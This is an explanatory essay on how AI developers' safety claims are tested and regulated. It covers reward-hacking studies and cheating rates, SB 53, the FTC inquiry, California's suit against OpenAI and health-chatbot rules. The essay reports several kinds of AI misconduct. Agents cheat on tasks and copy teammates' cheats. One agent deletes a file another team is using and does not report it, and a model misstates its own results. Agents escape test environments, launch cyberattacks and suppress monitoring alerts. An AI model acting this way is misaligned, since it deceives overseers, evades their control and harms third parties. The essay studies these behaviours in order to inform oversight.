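A supplement maker can test the same extract it sells, but AI developers sell one model with different safeguards, tools and instructions, so some mismatch between what they test and what they sell is normal. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Developers therefore have to test the model with safeguards off to support claims about its abilities, and with safeguards on to support claims about what the public can do with it.

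Customers also combine models in ways that developers may not have tried. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

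Vaid designed these agents' working conditions to make cheating visible and easy to copy, so the percentages do not apply to an ordinary office. But a company that runs agents in teams can't safely rely on a figure its supplier obtained by testing a model on its own.

### Reporting standards without agreed methods

People who test AI models for weapons risk have agreed on few methods but have made more progress on how to report the tests. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for how model reports describe chemical and biological evaluations. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers.

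Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how human experts perform on the same questions. The developer should also explain how the results fed into its conclusion, and which results would have counted as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. That last explanation would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2.

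The records that the FTC ordered Workado to keep contain some of the same information, but Workado only has to show them to the FTC, whereas STREAM is meant for published reports. Publishing a bioweapons test in full detail might help someone build a bioweapon. A developer could also meet every item in STREAM by clearly describing a poor test, though readers would at least be able to see that it was poor.

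### Outside measurements of cheating

Cheating on tasks is a good case for comparing developers' claims with outside evidence, because several groups have measured it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The company runs agents through 25 scenarios and reports how often they cheat. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant runs five times and gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

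The table includes rates for the Claude and Grok models, taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
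| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, but not the difference between the top and bottom of the table, which a buyer choosing an agent would want to know about. Google's three models alone range from 8% to nearly 63%, so a customer would learn very little from a general statement about the safety of "Gemini".

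Measured cheating rates can differ widely between tests even if each measurement is accurate, so these figures do not establish the models' true cheating rates. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in Anthropic's own tests an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated on 45% of coding problems and 24% of computer-use tasks that had no honest solution. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR saw Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another coding test.

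Even comparisons between models depend on the test. Gray Swan found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at the same rate. On the benchmark that peralice helped to run, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Anthropic could therefore find respectable support for claiming that Fable 5.2 "cheats a third as often as Opus 5.5," and a competitor could find as much for "no improvement."

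Instructions also affect how often a model cheats. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview not to cheat on the impossible coding problems, its cheating rate fell from 37.5% to 20%. With a similar instruction on the computer tasks, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%. Unless a developer states which prompt it used, a customer can't tell which figure to expect.

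Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at recognizing cheating. When peralice first read the transcripts that the grader had marked as cheating, they looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2's explanations were convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. To avoid relying on inspectors or judges, Efroni builds known loopholes into tasks, where software can detect their use automatically. The software would miss an unplanned loophole, but human inspectors and AI judges may miss it too.

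Public bodies have been careful to qualify their cheating figures. AISI treats its own as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model." A developer that wanted to advertise a low cheating rate would do well to name the tasks, the instructions and the method of detection. OpenAI could now substantiate "cheated in 0.8% of runs on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios," but not "doesn't cheat."

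### Is "we cannot rule out this risk" a disclaimer?

Developers already attach warnings to their own claims. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." Anthropic held its CB-2 judgment for Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty." These statements are disclaimers because they limit what a reader may take from a claim. They are also better than the supplement disclaimer, from which readers learn only that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim. For example, readers of OpenAI's sentence learn why they shouldn't infer safety from clean tests.

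Saying "we cannot rule out" a risk can also lead an AI developer to change its safeguards, whereas a supplement maker does not have to change its product because of the disclaimer on its label. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons risk.

But the developer decides whether to include such a warning, how to word it and where to put it. Anyone who read the Astra card in its first six days, or read only the launch page, missed OpenAI's addition. Google says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it may update its cards. Updating them is sensible, but a buyer may already have relied on the earlier version.

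A developer's warning can also be so vague that no result would contradict it. Moshood and colleagues quote one claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts." This is candid, but it gives no rate, so it would be equally true of a model that complied once in a million attempts and one that complied once in fifty. The company gets credit for frankness and some protection if things go wrong, but the reader learns little about how large the risk is.

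A regulator's wording would solve the problem of self-interest, and customers could find it in the same place for every product. But a single fixed sentence would repeat the main fault of the supplement disclaimer by treating well-tested and barely tested models alike. The FDA's wording for green tea and cancer avoids that fault because it grades the evidence. Someone at the agency would have to read the evidence and be able to judge it before writing such a sentence for a model.

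## State laws and a federal investigation on frontier developers' safety statements

California has made it illegal for frontier developers to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others under ordinary consumer protection law. No US agency grades the evidence behind a model's safety claims. The European Union's code of practice has developers explain their reasoning to a regulator in writing.

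### What California bans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

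The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, covering only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

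Anthropic's statement that a model fell short of CB-2 and Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's critical levels are clearly about catastrophic risk. A claim about bias or hallucinations almost certainly is not. "Best aligned" is harder to classify, because a badly aligned model might evade control, but most readers would probably take the phrase to be about everyday behavior. The ban therefore covers many risk and process claims and leaves most capability and behavior claims to the FTC.

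Within those limits, the ban is broader than advertising law in one respect: it doesn't depend on a sale. It applies to system cards, blog posts and television interviews. SB 53 does not define "materially." Under Section 5, a statement is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choices. But the legislature wrote SB 53 to inform the government and the public, so a court might ask whether a statement would have mattered to a state official or a resident who never bought anything from the company.

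A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who believed and repeated a baseless rumor about the company's model would probably meet only the first condition. Legislators added the exemption in late amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

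The exemption makes evidence relevant, but SB 53 is not a substantiation rule. The table compares how SB 53 and Section 5 treat a material statement that both laws cover.

| | The developer held reasonable evidence | The developer held no reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Lawful under both | Deceptive under Section 5, probably lawful under SB 53 |
| The statement is false | May be deceptive under Section 5, lawful under SB 53 if made in good faith | Unlawful under both |

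Suppose a developer announces, without testing its model, that the model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, and the announcement happens to be true. The FTC could object that customers would assume the developer had checked. California's attorney general could try the same argument by calling the statement misleading, but the act has no rule that an objective claim implies the developer has evidence for it, and a judge might not read one into it.

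This matters most for claims that something is absent, such as "our model has no hidden objectives." Seth and Sankarapu argued that tests of behavior cannot settle whether a model has a hidden objective. If they are right, the state would have great difficulty punishing that claim as false, because it would have to prove that the model has one. A regulator applying a substantiation rule would only have to show that the company's evidence was too weak for the claim.

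### What a developer must report

A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. Under the act, the company sets its own thresholds. It can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

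A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. A developer might therefore have an argument against the FTC that its card is technical reporting, but that defense would not help it against California.

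SB 53 requires developers to publish only summaries. A developer need not publish its test questions, its scoring rules or the results that would have changed its conclusions, and the act does not require it to keep them. The only express retention requirement applies to redactions. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Workado must keep far more records about its AI-text detector than SB 53 expressly requires for a bioweapons evaluation.

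Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. Legislators originally meant these assessments to be public, but the final act makes them confidential. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

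Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on severity and may not exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it, because the penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. California's unfair competition law, which covers many kinds of unlawful business practices, might provide a penalty.

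### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York relies mainly on required publication and penalties for false statements.

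SB 315 in Illinois also starts in 2027 and is broadly similar, but from 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. An auditor can't check much without records, so Illinois may in practice come closest of the three states to requiring developers to hold evidence.

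The European approach gives the regulator more information. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a model report before they put a model that poses systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) on the market. The report must justify the decision to release the model, explain the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That last item is close to what Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's CB-2 assessment.

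The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office may ask for more. Five samples could easily miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But the samples would show an official what inputs the test used and whether the grading made sense. Because the choice is random, the developer can't send only the most favorable ones, as the supplement makers who answered the inspector general could.

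The public may learn less from this system than from California's. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office does not approve the model by receiving the report, just as the FDA does not endorse a supplement claim by failing to object to it. The table compares these duties with the older rules.

| Rule | Hold evidence? | Publish it? | File it with a public body? | Avoid falsehood? |
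|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5, for advertising | Yes, before making the claim | No | Only on demand | Yes |
| Supplement rule | Yes, before making the claim | No | No, only the claim and a signed assurance | Yes |
| SB 53 | Not expressly | In summary | Only summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports | Yes, with a good-faith exemption |
| EU code | Yes, enough to justify release | In summary, where necessary | Yes, in a reasoned report | Yes, in what it tells the regulator |

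None of these rules requires developers to print a disclaimer or to get a public body's approval before releasing a model. A bill in the US Senate would require such approval.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test about a month after it took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that these safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

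OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, "based on proxy evaluations and confirmed by internal expert judgments."

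One disagreement is about what OpenAI promised. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed the plan or changed it before the release. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, so he had an interest in seeing it enforced, but his point about timing is good. OpenAI could have amended the framework and published its reasons. Instead, it explained its reading of the framework in a report on the model itself, so readers could not tell whether it was clarifying an old rule or making a new one.

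The other disagreement is about evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests it believes are reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project answered that the company could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The claim that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy in OpenAI's tests is fairly easy to support. But OpenAI used the result to justify leaving out safeguards, which required the broader claim that the model lacked the ability.

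The outcome could depend on which part of SB 53 the state used. The good-faith exemption covers only statements. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI would have violated its duty to follow it, even if the company had honestly misread it. Its public statement that it was "confident in our compliance" could still be exempt if that reading was reasonable. Ambiguity in the framework would help OpenAI defend its statement more than its conduct. It would help less under Section 5, because a seller is responsible for each reasonable meaning of a claim.

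Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. That would require several violations, and the act does not explain how to count them. The attorney general's office told her that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not announced any action over the release, so the allegation remains unresolved. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called a possible violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company must adopt a plan of its choice and "communicate honestly about it." His summary is roughly right, and it explains why the dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's framework and hardly about whether the model was safe to release.

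### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator.

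On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations and to make top executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that they concerned possible consumer protection violations, but would not discuss the inquiry further.

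The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. It has not announced a complaint against either company over these matters or found that either broke the law.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew. To win a deception case, it would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to them. In a hypothetical case, a developer writes on its website that it tests new models "in secure environments under constant supervision," and an agent then escapes and goes unnoticed for days.

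The FTC would have to establish what a reasonable customer understood by "secure." Few people think a secure bank can never be robbed, so one escape might not make the word false. "Constant supervision" is more specific and riskier for the company. The agency would also need to check dates. If the developer wrote the sentence in January and relaxed its monitoring in June, the statement may have been accurate at first, but leaving it on the website after June could be deceptive.

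Materiality would probably cause more argument than it does with supplements. A company could try to rebut the FTC's presumption that safety claims are material by arguing that someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails does not choose it for the quality of the developer's test environment. That may well be true of many subscribers, but the argument is less convincing for a hospital or bank that plans to let agents work inside its own network, since an agent that broke out of its developer's system might do the same in the customer's. The FTC has treated organizations as customers who can be misled, such as the schools that bought Evolv's scanners, so business buyers may be its best witnesses that safety claims affect purchases.

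The people harmed may not be customers. If an escaped agent attacks a company's servers, that company may not have read the developer's website, let alone relied on it, so deception law does not fit the injury well. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC could bring an unfairness case over careless testing without pointing to any statement. Such a case might be easier to win, but it would not settle how much evidence a developer needs before calling a model safe.

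METR's place in the inquiry is harder to interpret. The FTC Act generally does not cover genuine nonprofits, but the agency can demand documents from organizations it could not sue. The agency may want to compare what an evaluator found with what a developer published. No public information indicates that a developer interfered with METR's findings, as Evolv allegedly did with its tester's.

If the FTC brings a case, it will have trouble getting money for a first violation because of the 2021 Supreme Court decision that limited its claim against Quincy. It would more likely seek an order like Workado's. For a frontier developer, a 20-year duty to keep evidence for each safety claim and hand it over within days could matter more than a fine.

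### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September while monitoring compliance across the industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.

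An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint, however, describes the company's answers to the subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

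The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not cite SB 53, although legislators seem to have had this kind of process claim in mind when they wrote it. The state has good reasons to prefer the unfair competition law, which does not require it to connect each statement to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and does not excuse misleading statements made in good faith. The attorney general needs to show only that the statements were likely to deceive the public. The civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, much less than under SB 53, but Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he is challenging.

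SB 53's reporting rules did not help either. An incident counts as critical only if somebody dies or is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes, except when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's incident fell outside the rules and that the company disclosed it voluntarily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

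Materiality should be much easier to prove for statements about the user's own safety than for statements about test environments, because a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager cares whether it is safe. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had falsely assured users that its chatbot was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

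### Would developers say less?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that the state's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since they can avoid punishment by keeping quiet. The commenter thought this was especially true when a company's views went against prevailing opinion. The ban also applies to exaggeration, so a researcher who overstates a danger in an interview could in principle get the company into as much trouble as one who plays it down.

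SB 53's penalties alone are too small to stop a large company from making safety statements. If a statement had a 1% chance of bringing the maximum penalty, the expected cost would be $10,000. The good-faith exemption should lower that chance considerably for a researcher who gives an honest opinion and the reasons for it. Lawsuits under other laws, bad publicity and the cost of producing documents are more serious worries.

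The California lawsuit strengthens the objection. According to Boone, Bonta supported his case partly with OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at a rival developer could conclude that publishing such findings gives the state evidence. The suit mainly targets OpenAI's earlier reassurance, so the lawyer should advise the company to promise less. But a cautious company might well promise less and also stop publishing its findings, which are more valuable to the public than the promises.

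A large developer can no longer stay silent altogether. It must publish a framework and summarize its risk assessments with each new model, and the penalty for omitting a required document is as high as the penalty for a false statement. If it found that a model could help with a weapon, it could not lawfully leave that result out of the summary merely because it was awkward.

That reply covers only the disclosures the law requires, though. A document much shorter than Anthropic's September system card could probably satisfy SB 53. Nothing in the act clearly required Anthropic to publish how often Mythos 5.2 acted on the belief that it was in a test, or OpenAI to add that clean results do not establish reliability. The act only encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices. Stricter liability for statements could therefore lead developers to publish shorter system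 cards, unless the law also required them to include more. The items in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would be a sensible place to start.

This difficulty does not arise in supplement law, because structure/function claims are always voluntary. A fish oil company must list its ingredients, but it does not have to state that fish oil supports the heart. If it lacks evidence, it can remove the claim and keep selling the capsules, and buyers lose only an unsupported claim. When the threat of liability makes supplement companies say less about benefits, the law is mostly working as intended.

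Silence about a frontier model can leave the public worse off than an imperfect statement would. A developer that has run only two weak tests for weapons risk should not be able to advertise its model as safe on that basis, but people still need to know how few tests it ran and how weak they were. A substantiation duty for AI could apply to the developer's conclusions, requiring good evidence before it states that a model is below a risk threshold. Without that evidence, the developer would still have to publish its test results and say that it does not know whether the model is below the threshold.

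## Wellness claims, disease claims and disclaimers in health chatbots

Congress and the FDA have sorted claims about health software into classes with different duties, much as they did for supplements. California's ban on misleading statements does not sort AI developers' claims this way. The FDA generally will not treat a chatbot as a medical device if the company says it helps people relax, but a company that says the same chatbot treats depression is probably selling a device and may need the FDA's permission before doing so.

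### The general wellness policy

The legal definition of a medical device, like that of a drug, covers products that sellers intend to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. In 2016 Congress excluded software intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6 to replace a 2019 version. The guidance also covers products that may legally be devices, such as some wearable sensors. The FDA does not intend to examine these products if they are only for wellness and pose a low risk.

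The FDA accepts two kinds of wellness claim. The first mentions no disease and concerns things such as weight, fitness, stress, sleep, self-esteem or mental acuity. The FDA's examples include claims to improve the flow of qi "energy," so a claim can apparently qualify with little scientific support. The second names a chronic disease, but says only that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it. Peer-reviewed research or statements from medical organizations must show that the link between the habit and the disease is generally accepted. A supplement maker would need the FDA's authorization for such a claim, but a software company can decide for itself that a link is generally accepted.

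The table sorts four hypothetical chatbot claims.

| Claim | Wellness claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you unwind and keep a regular bedtime" | Yes | Relaxation and sleep, with no mention of disease |
| "Coaches calming exercises that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Probably | Close to the FDA's own examples, if the link is generally accepted |
| "Your AI therapist, day or night" | Unclear | Names no disease, but people usually see a therapist for treatment |
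| "Treats mild depression" | No | Promises to treat a disease |

The guidance doesn't mention depression or chatbots, but the FDA rules out the claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder," and there is no obvious reason to judge depression differently. Calling a chatbot an "AI therapist" raises the same problem as the FTC's hypothetical product "Cold Away," because buyers infer a disease claim that the seller didn't state.

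This sorting depends on what the seller claims, not on the model. Suppose two companies license the same model and give it the same instructions, but one sells its app for winding down at night and the other for treating depression. Only the second is clearly selling a medical device, although a user who typed the same message into both apps would get much the same reply. The distinction makes some sense, because a depressed person is more likely to pick the app that promises treatment, and more likely to give up other treatment for it. But depressed people will use the bedtime app too, and many will use a general chatbot whose developer makes no health claim.

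Unlike a capsule, a chatbot can also make a disease claim after the sale. A user of the bedtime app may write that she has felt hopeless for a month, and the model may answer that she has depression and suggest a treatment plan. The FDA lists features that disqualify a wellness product, including treatment guidance and references to specific diseases in the product's advertising, user interface or functionality. The list follows a passage about sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, so it is uncertain how far the FDA would apply it to a conversation. Read literally, it would even exclude the FDA's own example of an app for living well with anxiety. In *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), the law firm Covington noted "a few ambiguities" in the revised policy. A careful seller would have to control what its model tells users as well as its advertising.

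The FDA's test for low risk was plainly written with hardware in mind. The criteria are whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as a laser, that could be unsafe without specific controls. A chatbot is neither invasive nor implanted, but it is fair to ask whether it could be unsafe without controls, since families have sued over chatbots that they say contributed to suicides. The seller of a pure wellness app may never have to answer that question, though, because Congress's exclusion for software depends on the intended use, and the text the FDA quotes contains no test of risk.

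In several ways, the policy requires less of a software company than the supplement rule requires of a fish oil company. The software company does not have to notify the FDA of its claim or print a disclaimer. The guidance also has no general requirement to hold evidence, although clinical-looking values displayed by a wearable need to be validated. The FDA cautions in the guidance that coverage by the policy "does not establish" that a product is safe or effective, but users are unlikely to see this. A company that advertises "reduces stress" still needs support for the claim under Section 5.

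### Supplement, drug, yoga instructor or primary care provider

Some researchers who build these tools have used the supplement comparison to work out what a responsible wellbeing chatbot would be. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 experts in health technology, ethics and policy. The experts agreed on little at first, but all recognized a difference between tools that resemble supplements and tools that resemble over-the-counter drugs. The researchers then read more than 100 US policy documents, which led them to add two services to the comparison, primary care and yoga instruction. They discussed the results with some of the original experts and six new ones, all clinicians or clinical researchers. They deliberately did not interview users, so the study can't show what people expect from such an app.

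The four comparisons differ in what the seller guarantees and in whether the tool works more like a product or a service. The main example is cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

| The tool is like | What the seller guarantees | Risks that the experts put first |
|---|---|---|
| An over-the-counter drug | Relief of a specific condition, as with a CBT chatbot tested in clinical trials | Harm, ineffectiveness and unequal access |
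| A primary care provider | Effective treatment, or else an effective referral to someone who can provide it | Harm, ineffectiveness and unequal access |
| A supplement | Very little; the tool contains a proven method but may not deliver it well | Users give up clinical care, friends or other self-care, or get too rosy a picture of mental illness |
| A yoga instructor | Very little, although good or bad instruction can change the benefit | Users give up clinical care, friends or other self-care, or get too rosy a picture of mental illness |

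The experts thought that a responsible tool needed an "active ingredient," a mechanism with evidence behind it. None of them cited a tool without one, such as ordinary ChatGPT used to relieve stress, as an example of responsible design. Cooper and colleagues urge designers to include at least a proven ingredient, which they say the FDA already requires of supplements. That overstates the strength of the supplement rule, as the inspector general's review of companies' evidence showed.

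Evidence for an ingredient, such as CBT, is also not evidence for the chatbot. A trial in which human therapists delivered CBT does not show that a language model delivers it well. The FDA makes the same objection when a company relies on studies of a food to support claims about a capsule. Yoga is a better comparison than supplements here, because a bad instructor can spoil a good exercise, while a shop that sells vitamin C has little effect on whether it works.

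The experts disagreed about whether a supplement-like chatbot is responsible at all. One saw nothing wrong with an ineffective tool unless somebody could prove it harmed a person. Others thought limited usefulness was enough to disqualify it. The tolerant view is hard to reconcile with the experts' own list of risks. If a user talks to a chatbot when she should be seeing a psychiatrist, she is harmed largely because the chatbot does not work as well. The tolerant view is also more lenient than Section 5, which applies even to a harmless but useless "stress reducer".

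The experts were also divided over tools that help many people but endanger a few. Most of those with medical or health policy backgrounds would accept such a tool if the seller disclosed the risk. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that carries roughly a one in 1,000 chance of a serious and possibly fatal skin reaction. Experts in ethics and design were more reluctant to weigh some users' deaths against other users' benefits. The seller of a supplement-like chatbot can't easily make the argument used for lamotrigine, because the seller guarantees no benefit to weigh against the risk.

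Sellers also have a commercial reason to stick to wellness claims, which are easier to make and which most fish oil sellers choose too. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that delivered CBT through fixed rules, once operated in more than 120 countries. It shut down while seeking FDA approval. According to Cooper and colleagues, it did so partly because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate such a system, and partly because it faced competition from language-model tools that did not seek approval.

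Cooper and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to warn users prominently that a chatbot is not a substitute for clinical care, even if the warning deterred some vulnerable users. One of their experts pointed out that people eat potato chips with the nutrition label right in front of them.

### Medical warnings in chatbots' answers

A disclaimer on an AI product can qualify a single answer ("I am not a doctor"), the whole product (the notice under ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes), or a claim the developer makes about the product. The supplement disclaimer is the third type, since the law attaches it to the seller's claim and does not require it on a bottle without one. Nearly all the research on AI disclaimers concerns the first two types.

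Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers may be disappearing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The questions came from common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. The researchers also asked models to interpret 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They submitted everything to each model three times and looked for explicit disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice."

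The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is weak evidence about the industry in 2022. That model's warnings were also badly distributed across topics, appearing in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication, where a mistake about a drug interaction could be dangerous. The decline was also uneven across companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

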